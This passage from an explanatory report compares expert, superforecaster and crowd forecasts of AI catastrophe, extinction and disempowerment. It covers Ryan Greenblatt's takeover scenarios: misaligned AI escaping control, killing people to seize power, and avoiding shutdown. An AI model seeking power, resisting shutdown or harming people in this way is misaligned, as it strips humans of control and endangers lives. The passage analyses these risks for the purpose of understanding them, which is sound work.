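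None of this settles which group is right about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so short-run accuracy gives little reason to trust one side over the other. Near-term questions also do little to separate the two sides, because participants agreed far more about what AI would soon be able to do than about how dangerous it would be.

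The surprise about AI progress is relevant mainly to timing. It should probably lead superforecasters to expect powerful AI sooner, but that alone seems unlikely to bring them to the experts' view. Even assuming AGI by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, half the experts' figure without that assumption. The rest of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do and whether people could control it, and a mathematics contest provides little evidence about either.

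Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, noticed that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The pattern would also appear if worried participants thought the danger would come from systems that did not exist yet. These participants also overestimated how much long-range AI risk others would see, which suggests that they misjudged their peers but not necessarily the risk. In a 2023 follow-up with people who disagreed strongly, the two sides gave 20% and 0.12% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

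More outcomes will become known in 2030. Some will help show which group is right, such as whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. But the absence of a catastrophe will reveal very little. The experts gave a 95% chance that no AI catastrophe would happen by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 99.27%. Suppose someone initially thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe happens by 2050, Bayes' rule lowers the chance they should give the experts of being right from 50% to 49%. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already described slow feedback and the lack of good short-run proxies as basic problems for such forecasts in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

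### More recent forecasts from the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, for an AI catastrophe with the same basic threshold as in 2022. This time, panellists answered separately for different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

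| Median expert forecast of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 for 2030 and by five for the later dates. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would become large enough to pass the threshold, because some expected smaller accidents to lead to safeguards first.

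Even the figures for rapid progress are no higher than the tournament experts' forecasts for 2050 and 2100, which were 5% and 12% with no assumption about the speed of progress. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022, because the new panel includes economists and other specialists who may always have been less worried than the tournament's 30 AI experts. Combining the two rows into one forecast would require a probability for each scenario, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of an earlier question about those probabilities, as described in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in the eighth wave gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected this in 2050. The typical expert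 therefore probably did not expect the rapid scenario by 2030.

Panellists also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median was 15% if AI progress is rapid. The institute calculated each person's ratio of AI risk to total risk, which avoids the problem of dividing one median by another. The median expert attributed 67% of total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

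These percentages depend on what people count as an AI catastrophe. Some panellists argued that AI was becoming so involved in every kind of danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought that the main dangers apart from AI were still large. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen, one forecaster might attribute the deaths to AI and another to biotechnology. Adding an AI forecast to a pandemic forecast could therefore count the same disaster twice.

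The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave it a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. They most often expected it to result from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Superforecasters thus rated this smaller event slightly more likely than experts did, although in the tournament they had rated catastrophe and extinction much less likely. The panel and the tournament had partly different participants, but the contrast suggests that superforecasters are much more skeptical of the extreme outcomes than of AI doing serious harm.

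The institute's summaries of Waves 8, 9 and 10 report no question about human extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, Wave 8 covered timelines and AI's effects on society, and Wave 10 covered benefits such as longer lives and faster economic growth. The panel gives a newer estimate of catastrophe, but the share of that risk attributed to extinction still comes from the 2022 tournament. Applying the tournament experts' 25% share to the panel's 10% forecast under rapid progress would give a 2.5% chance of extinction by 2100. This is only a rough illustration, because it combines forecasts from two different panels made almost four years apart.

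### A ladder of severity

Other studies have set the threshold elsewhere. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy.

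The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments take no extra measures against them. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts estimated that practical, cost-effective measures would reduce both to 12%. Readers cannot add these figures together because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon would fit both of the top two.

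The Delphi figures are far higher than the tournament's 0.01% and 0.35% for AI catastrophe by 2030, largely because the Delphi threshold is so much lower. It is a million deaths, while the tournament's is a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million. The Delphi study's financial threshold is lower still, since Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so an AI-enabled cyberattack could count as "catastrophic" without killing anyone.

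The threshold does not explain the whole difference, though. Wave 9's smaller harm event requires only 50 deaths or the same $100 billion, so it should be easier to reach. Multiplying the experts' 62% by their one-in-four chance that such an event would happen by 2031 gives about 16%, lower than the Delphi average for a single kind of risk. Intangible harms, which Wave 9 left out, may account for this. The Delphi study also reports means instead of medians, and its experts rated only risks in their own fields.

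In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks answered an informal poll on how likely each danger was to kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion people, or cause human extinction by 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports median probabilities of 10%, 5% and 5% for superintelligent AI, and 30%, 10% and 1% for nuclear war. Taken literally, the AI figures imply that any superintelligent AI that killed a billion people would kill everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

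Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, divides the problem into a chain of conditional questions. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%...?*, asked for the overall chance of a catastrophe, which forecasters later put at 35%. If one occurs, they see a 25% chance that a failure of AI will be the cause, according to Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*. A further question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) asks whether an AI catastrophe, if it happens, will reduce the population by 95% or more, and the forecast is 30%. Multiplying gives

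35% × 25% ≈ 9% for an AI catastrophe

35% × 25% × 30% ≈ 3% for one that kills at least 95% of people

The last probability in this chain is unstable. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* recorded it at 68% around October 2024, when the earlier two stood at 30% and 37%. Multiplying the earlier two gave 11% for an AI catastrophe, and multiplying all three gave 7.5% for one that killed at least 95% of people. The first estimate later fell only slightly, but the second fell by almost two-thirds. New forecasters had joined by then, and a different crowd answered each question, so the drop may not reflect any change of mind. A 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people alive, so this threshold is still far from extinction.

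The table arranges these forecasts by severity:

| Severity | Forecasters | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | Wave 9 experts | By 2050 | 62% |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | Wave 9 superforecasters | By 2050 | 70% |
| A million deaths, $100 billion lost or comparable intangible harm | Delphi experts | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Up to 21.5% for one kind of risk |
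| A million deaths | 2008 conference | By 2100 | 10% |
| 10% of humanity within five years | Wave 9 experts | By 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| 10% of humanity within five years | Tournament AI experts | By 2100 | 12% |
| 10% of humanity within five years | Tournament superforecasters | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| 10% of humanity within five years | Metaculus | By 2100 | About 9% |
| A billion deaths | 2008 conference | By 2100 | 5% |
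| 95% of humanity | Metaculus | By 2100 | About 3% |
| All but 5,000 people | Tournament AI experts | By 2100 | 3% |
| All but 5,000 people | Tournament superforecasters | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Everyone | 2008 conference | By 2100 | 5% |

Comparing forecasts from different groups can give nonsensical results. Participants at the 2008 conference gave a million deaths a lower probability than the tournament's AI experts gave 800 million. Comparisons within a group are safer, and suggest that as the number of deaths rises, the probability falls steeply at first and then more slowly. The Wave 9 experts' forecasts for 2050 drop from 62% for the smaller harm event to between 1% and 5% for a catastrophe. The tournament experts' forecasts fall only from 12% for a catastrophe to 3% for extinction. Many forecasters may think that most AI accidents will be limited, but that an AI system able and willing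 to kill hundreds of millions of people might not stop there.

### Losses of control without mass deaths

A death threshold can miss very large losses. If AI systems seized power and killed one person in twenty, the tournament's organisers would count neither a catastrophe nor an extinction. They also wouldn't count a slower disaster in which AI-driven changes to the economy killed an extra 1.5% of the population every year for 20 years. About a quarter of humanity would die, but less than 10% would die in any five-year period. A gradual handover of decisions to AI might involve no deaths at all.

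Two of the studies come closer to measuring such outcomes. In Wave 9, the institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two are today, China and Russia. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance of at least four and a 5% chance of at least five. However, these forecasts are about people losing political freedom to other humans, and a country that becomes authoritarian may later recover.

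The Delphi study counts a permanent loss of freedom as a catastrophe, because its definition includes "authoritarian lock-in". One of its 24 risks is the loss of human agency, which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes as handing over key decisions in ways that may leave people disempowered. This risk, like the other 23, still had at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome with practical safeguards in place, but that outcome could be a financial loss from which people recover. The study's scale groups lock-in with disasters that kill one million people, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it may belong with those that kill over 100 million.

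The tournament's figures don't measure the risk of a loss of control to AI that kills no one. Someone who gives that outcome a 40% chance and someone who thinks it impossible could both answer 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction.

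## A forecast that listed the outcomes separately

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small study that came closer to separating the outcomes. It asked 22 people about existential catastrophe, and then for separate probabilities of extinction, population collapse and widespread misery. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the study as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute published the results in March 2024, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

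In the best-known result, the two sides gave probabilities of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. A survey in the appendix listed the outcomes separately. It suggests that the two sides disagreed enormously about extinction but gave the other disasters on the list a similar total probability.

### Two groups chosen to disagree

The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to give an existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. It first looked for them through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

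For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the long-run risk.

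One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance by the end of 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. The institute calculated that learning the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair.

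The discussions changed few minds. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring, shortly after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the most worried sceptic's estimate was 2% and the least worried concerned participant's was 2.4%. The institute had picked people from opposite ends of the debate, so the size of the gap partly reflects that selection.

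### What counted as an existential catastrophe

The main question used a narrow definition of existential catastrophe. Humanity had to go extinct or suffer an "unrecoverable collapse", which could happen in either of two ways:

- The world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years.
- The human population stays below one million for at least a million years.

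Either collapse had to begin before 2100. One sceptic worked out that an economy less than 1% of its current size would probably mean the death of at least 85% of people. The definition leaves out Ord's third category, unrecoverable dystopia, and any AI takeover that spares a few million people and keeps the economy running. In the earlier notation, the question covers *E* plus the small part of *D* in which civilisation collapses permanently.

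AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of the funder's researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. So a war or an engineered pandemic could count even if humans started it.

The definition used in the main question affected the answers. One concerned participant cut their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that people would survive, at least at first. For example, an AI system might need time to use up the resources that humans depend on, or might preserve some people to trade with distant aliens. The participant put 10% on takeovers without extinction, so their lower answer to the main question did not mean they thought a takeover was less likely.

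The institute also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics, a 32-fold difference, compared with about 170-fold on the main question. Dividing each group's median for existential catastrophe by its median for this event gives 63% for the concerned group and 12% for the sceptics.

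The two sides disagreed about whether a disaster on this scale would lead to extinction. A concerned participant argued that an AI system willing to kill 60% of people would probably not care about sparing the rest. It might kill them to seize their resources, to remove a threat or as a side effect of building on a huge scale. Sceptics replied that violence is risky and uses up resources and, as in the tournament, that an AI system would have little reason to hunt people down. It might instead subjugate people or cooperate with them on unequal terms. One sceptic added that an effectively immortal system could sterilise humanity slowly, in which case extinction might begin this century but end much later.

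### Eleven possible futures

At a participant's suggestion, the institute surveyed both groups on eleven outcomes by 2100, worded so that no two could happen together. It asked them to assume that nothing other than AI would cause extinction first. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The table gives the medians for the six bad outcomes, with sums and shares calculated from them:

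| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction: humans use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Extinction: AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| Extinction: accident or side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls below half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly from human misuse of AI | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly from misaligned AI, accidents or side effects | 1% | 2.5% |
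| **Sum of the three kinds of extinction** | **15.5%** | **0.06%** |
| **Sum of all six** | **23.5%** | **7.56%** |
| **Extinction's share of the six** | **66%** | **0.8%** |

Very low well-being means a score below 4 out of 10 in the median country, on the World Happiness Report's scale for how people rate their lives. The median country for 2020 to 2022 was Bolivia, with 5.7. The measure counts countries equally regardless of population, so an AI-run police state that made a billion people miserable might barely affect it.

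The groups disagree about the mix of outcomes as well as the total risk. Extinction makes up about two-thirds of the risk for the concerned group and less than a hundredth for the sceptics. The other three outcomes add up to 8% for the concerned group and 7.5% for the sceptics, so extinction accounts for nearly all of the difference between the totals.

Although the totals are similar, the concerned group put 5 of its 8 points on a fall in population, while the sceptics put 6.5 of their 7.5 points on misery. The sceptics thought widespread misery more likely than the concerned group did, both from misuse, such as a global surveillance state, and from AI that nobody had directed to do harm. This may be because someone who expects a hostile AI system to kill everyone has less probability left for futures in which AI goes badly but people survive.

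The remaining five outcomes were mostly benign:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI developed but not widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| Powerful AI not developed | 12% | 10% |
| Other | 4% | 1% |

The concerned group was nearly three times as likely as the sceptics to expect a very happy world. The sceptics expected AI to change the world less, for better or worse, although they were just as confident that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100.

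### Do the sums hold up?

The eleven medians add up to 91.5% for the concerned group and 78% for the sceptics, because medians need not sum to 100%. Both groups also directly estimated the chance that any of the six bad outcomes would happen before 2100, which allows a partial check. The sceptics' median was 7.6%, almost exactly the sum of their medians for the six outcomes. The concerned group's was 35%, which is 11.5 points more than the sum of theirs.

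Extinction's share is 77% (27 out of 35) if all of those missing points belong to it, and 44% (15.5 out of 35) if none do. Both figures are more than 50 times the sceptics' share.

The concerned group put the chance of 60% of humanity dying at 32%. Such a disaster would almost always leave the population below half its 2023 level, so the first four outcomes together should be at least as likely, but the group's forecasts for them add up to only 20.5%. Adding the missing 11.5 points brings the total to exactly 32%. With so few people in the group, the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the missing points belong to extinction or a collapse in population rather than to misery.

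The sceptics' share is also fragile because it depends on hundredths of a percentage point. If the sceptics had given extinction ten times the probability, its share would have risen from 0.8% to about 7%. One sceptic raised their estimate for the main question a hundredfold during the project, from one in 100 million to one in a million, and admitted that the last change had very little logic behind it. Another's estimate rose a thousandfold when they corrected a typing error. The sceptics clearly thought extinction much less likely than the other outcomes, but their estimates are too imprecise to tell whether its share was nearer 1% or 5%.

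The small samples weaken every row of the tables. In a group of 11, the median is the sixth-highest answer, and one or two different recruits could change it noticeably. Only ten people in each group gave a probability for AI intentionally causing extinction. The institute also discarded one sceptic's answers to four questions because of a mistake in the wording. Since it chose the groups for their views, averaging 66% and 0.8% would not give the opinion of any wider population.

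The opinions also date from the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was new, and some participants might answer differently today.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The gap between the groups shrinks when the forecast covers a much longer period. The institute asked for the chance that one of the six bad outcomes would happen in each of three periods, and for the chance that none would happen in the next 1,000 years:

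| When one of the six outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues subtract the last row from 100% and report a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Adding the first three rows instead gives 39% and 39.6%, so the groups would almost agree on the total. On either calculation, they differ mainly on timing. The concerned group expects most of the danger this century, while the sceptics spread it over the next thousand years.

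This is weaker agreement than it seems, because the institute asked about the later periods only with a question that combined the outcomes. A sceptic who expects a miserable surveillance state in 2400 and a concerned participant who expects extinction in 2060 would both raise the same total. The sceptics' tiny extinction share for this century may also not hold for later ones. One sceptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd to 24th centuries, because they expected superintelligent AI to take a long time to arrive, more time to become misaligned and still more to kill everyone.

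### The takeovers that the definition missed

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the institute's main definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He saw no reason why a takeover would normally make the economy collapse or reduce the population below a million. He expected that the economy would grow enormously and that whoever held power would keep some humans alive.

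Greenblatt gave five examples of futures that he would call existential catastrophes but the institute would not:

- AI systems kill hundreds of millions or billions of people while taking over. They later give the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, which is still enough to support a vast population.
- AI systems gain control of an AI company, then of a powerful country. They gather power through trade and diplomacy, and at no point does mass killing serve their interests. At first it would offend their human allies, and by the time they no longer need allies it would gain them nothing.
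- After negotiations, AI systems receive legal rights. They compete peacefully and eventually earn most of the world's wealth and power.
- AI systems escape human control and keep people alive for purposes of their own, such as gloating over them or forcing them to perform some activity.
- AI systems kill nearly everyone, freeze fewer than a million people and later restore humanity with a moderate share of resources.

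All five are disempowerment with survivors, or *D*. If someone with Greenblatt's views answered the main question with 10%, their full estimate for existential catastrophe through takeover would be about 40%, and extinction could account for at most a quarter of it. By contrast, for the concerned participant who gave 55% to the main question and another 10% to takeovers without extinction, the institute's definition covered about 85% of the combined risk.

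Greenblatt accepted that people may disagree about how bad the second and third examples are, since everyone alive at the time might live a full and comfortable life. He counted them because humanity would have lost most of its long-run potential, so part of his objection is a judgement about value.

The institute replied that it had wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but that after several interviews with experts it still had no satisfactory way for a judge to decide whether a dystopia was unrecoverable or humanity's long-term potential was gone. Its advisers on the concerned side thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk, and the institute thought the concerned group's high answers supported this. But those answers don't measure how much risk was left out, because the institute did not ask the group for the probability of existential catastrophes outside that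 definition. One participant volunteered the 10% for takeovers without extinction.

Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in control would be able to kill or torture humans easily. This avoids having to predict what they will do with their power. That test alone would also count AI systems that people had deliberately and happily chosen as successors, so he also required that either nobody intended the systems to take over or the people who chose them would regret it on seeing the result. A judge would then have to decide what those people would have thought, and Greenblatt regretted that the test had to be so complicated.

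### When AI becomes the main force in the world

The study did include one question about who holds power. Participants said when, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

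The sceptics expected powerful AI this century but thought a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also expected physical abilities to lag behind mental ones, and thought there was a good chance that cost or deliberate human decisions would keep powerful AI from being widely used.

The question doesn't measure disempowerment directly, because its answer is a date, not a probability. It also covers futures in which people willingly hand decisions to AI advisers, and it is unclear how to answer it if humans and AI merge. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

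Still, the answers suggest that much of the predicted displacement falls outside the six bad outcomes. The institute interpreted "never" as a belief that displacement was less than 50% likely, so an answer of 2045 presumably means at least a 50% chance by then. Suppose a concerned participant held both of the group's medians, 2045 for displacement and 35% for any of the six bad outcomes before 2100. That participant would have to see at least a 15% chance that AI displaces humans without causing extinction, halving the population or making people miserable. This may include both welcome handovers and futures in which people are comfortable but permanently disempowered.

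The eleven outcomes do not separate disempowerment from other futures in which people survive. The outcomes with medium or high well-being would include both a comfortable life under AI rule and futures in which people remain in charge. The outcomes with very low well-being or a halved population could be disempowerment, or disasters from which people recover. The survey therefore gives an estimate of *E*, but the concerned group's *D* could be anything from zero to about 56%, the sum of its medians for every outcome in which people might be living under AI rule.

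### Why a split by cause is different

An earlier survey divided existential catastrophe by cause. Clarke, apc and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report answers from 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers they contacted in August 2020. They told respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and asked how likely each of these scenarios was to be the explanation:

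- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AI systems learn to seek influence, and humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans worse.
- People deliberately misuse AI in some other way.

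The median for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" received 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly despite the similar medians, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Their median confidence in their own answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The median respondent assigned a combined 50% of the risk to the first three scenarios, in which AI systems take control of the future or push it in directions that people do not want.

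The extinction share can't be worked out from that 50%, because the same cause can lead to different outcomes. The second scenario's description even includes both extinction and loss of influence. To get the extinction share, a forecaster would have to multiply each cause's share by the chance that a catastrophe with that cause ends in extinction, then add the results. Suppose the first three scenarios account for half of existential catastrophes, and 10% of the other half end in extinction. Extinction's overall share is then 50% if 90% of the catastrophes from the first three scenarios end in extinction, but 15% if only 20% do. Clarke and colleagues asked for each cause's share, but not for the chance that it would lead to extinction.

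The 2023 survey divided extinction and misery by cause, but not the fall in population, so the shares here exclude that outcome. The concerned group put 0.5% on extinction through deliberate human misuse and 2% on misery through misuse, which makes extinction a fifth of that risk. For harm that humans did not intend, the group put 15% on extinction and 1% on misery, which makes extinction's share 94%. A concerned participant who came to worry more about human misuse and less about misaligned AI could keep the same total risk and still expect extinction to make up much less of it.

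## Estimating extinction given an AI takeover

Clarke and colleagues did not ask how likely each cause of catastrophe was to end in extinction. For AI takeover, a few people have since tried to answer that question. Their answers offer another way to split the risk, by multiplying probabilities as Carlsmith did:

*P*(extinction through takeover) = *P*(takeover) × *P*(extinction given takeover)

Suppose three forecasters all see a 20% chance of a takeover but disagree about what would follow:

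| Extinction given takeover | Extinction through takeover | Takeover with survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 18% |
| 25% | 5% | 15% |
| 95% | 19% | 1% |

If all three were considering only the danger of takeover, they would each answer 20% to a question that combined extinction with disempowerment, even though their highest probability of extinction is more than nine times their lowest.

The product leaves out extinction without a takeover, for instance in a war between humans who use AI-designed weapons. If the same forecasters put the chance of extinction at 1% when there is no takeover, and the chance of no takeover is 80%, each must add 0.8 percentage points to their estimate. This is a small change to an estimate of 19%, but it raises an estimate of 2% to 2.8%.

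### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate. He had objected that the Forecasting Research Institute's definition missed most of the takeovers he expected. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI systems would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction, and that on average about half of all living people would die. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

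He defines death and extinction in unusual ways. A person counts as dead if AI systems, without the person's informed consent, alter them in a way they would consider as bad as death or turn them into someone extremely different. Uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as software, counts as death only if the person neither agreed to it nor would accept it on reflection. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to be dead in this sense within 300 years. If people knowingly choose to die out or to become something very unlike humans, he does not count that as extinction.

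Greenblatt expects most deaths within a few years of a takeover but thinks full extinction could take much longer. Multiplying his 25% by the chance of a takeover before 2100 therefore gives the chance of a takeover this century that eventually leads to extinction, perhaps in the 2200s. That is higher than the chance of extinction by 2100. He also leaves out cases where AI systems gain power through deals with humans that they largely honour, so the 25% does not cover every way humans could lose control to AI.

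Greenblatt considers three ways in which a takeover could kill people:

- Industrial expansion could make Earth uninhabitable. AI systems might boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials. He gives this a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction.
- AI systems might actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans feature heavily in training data, so a system could end up with strange preferences about them. He gives this an 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction.
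- Killing people might help AI systems to seize power or keep it, and failed attempts along the way could also be deadly. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, he expects this to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

The three extinction figures add up to 24%, which he rounds to about 25%. Treating them as independent gives 22%, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter.

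In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. Total expected deaths are therefore

25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

or about half of humanity. Greenblatt doesn't show how he reached 35%, but his other figures roughly support it. Among futures without extinction, they imply average losses of about 16% from industrial expansion, 21% from the takeover itself and 3% from hostile motives. Together these come to about 36%, if they are independent.

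### Is survival cheap enough?

The figure for industrial expansion depends on an argument that AI systems could keep humans alive while giving up almost nothing. Greenblatt thinks they could move people into shelters or do more of their building in space. Moving people into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Some distant galaxies would move out of reach during the delay, but he puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the systems would eventually control. Keeping people only as uploads might use a trillionth of those resources.

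The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar argument in May 2026, in a reply to Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* Longtermists give great weight to the far future. MacAskill calculates that all of today's civilisation needs about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AI systems with a slight reason to keep humans would be enough for humanity to survive. These systems might feel some concern or nostalgia, want to keep promises made to human allies, or want people for experiments.

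Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems have at least a small motive to spare people at 85%. He first allows a 20% chance that the motive would not be enough, which gives

85% × 80% = 68%

for survival. He then lowers the 20% to 15%, because the systems might care much more than slightly, and survival rises to 72%. The remaining 28% falls to about 25% because some systems may not want to expand quickly at all.

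A small motive to spare people might not be enough if the system strongly prefers rewards now, since even a month's delay could matter a great deal to it. Greenblatt replies that such a system would gain less from a takeover, which takes time, and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans. This is a reasonable argument that few of the systems that take over will be impatient, but it is not a reason to expect an impatient one to spare people.

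Competition seems a more serious problem. If many AI systems are racing to expand and cannot coordinate, any system that stops to protect people could lose a substantial share of its resources to rivals. MacAskill may be right that only a few systems need to care, but those few would also need enough power to keep the others away from the shelters. Greenblatt accepts that, without coordination or active resistance, systems that want to expand rapidly would do so regardless of what the rest prefer.

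A motive can also be too weak to lead to action. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations rarely act on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when these would take few resources. He considers it plausible but unlikely that AI systems would behave the same way, since they might be better at handling such details during a huge industrial project.

Several commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* reject the inference that an AI system with "slight caring" for humans would give them a slight share of its resources. One gives the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI system might likewise prefer a universe with humans to an identical one without them, yet prefer gaining one more galaxy to keeping the humans. Even a billionth of the resources within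 its reach could be an enormous amount.

Greenblatt answers that by a small motive he means a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources, however large they are. He argues that even people who care mainly about total welfare would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His answer clarifies the definition but makes the 85% harder to defend, because a system that only slightly prefers human survival no longer counts as having a small motive.

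Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI system that captures the rest to leave us our portion with asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. The example shows that people don't get something merely because someone else would lose little by providing it. But refusing to give a stranger $77 is different from killing a stranger to gain $77, which very few billionaires would do. The AI system's choice looks more like killing for a small gain, so much depends on whether AI systems would share the human reluctance to kill.

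One commenter doubts that AIs would respect the wishes of existing beings, arguing that this is a narrow target and that a developer who could hit it would already have solved most of the problem of making AI safe. Greenblatt thinks ordinary commercial training is reasonably likely to produce a weak form of this respect by default, as evolution did in humans. Another commenter replies that humans are only one example.

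### How much depends on trade

Greenblatt suggests that AI systems might keep people alive for a reward as well as out of kindness. The reward could come from aliens they meet later, or through acausal trade, a proposed bargain between agents who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return. For example, humans who kept control in one branch of a quantum multiverse might give an AI system there something it values, in exchange for similar systems in other branches sparing their humans.

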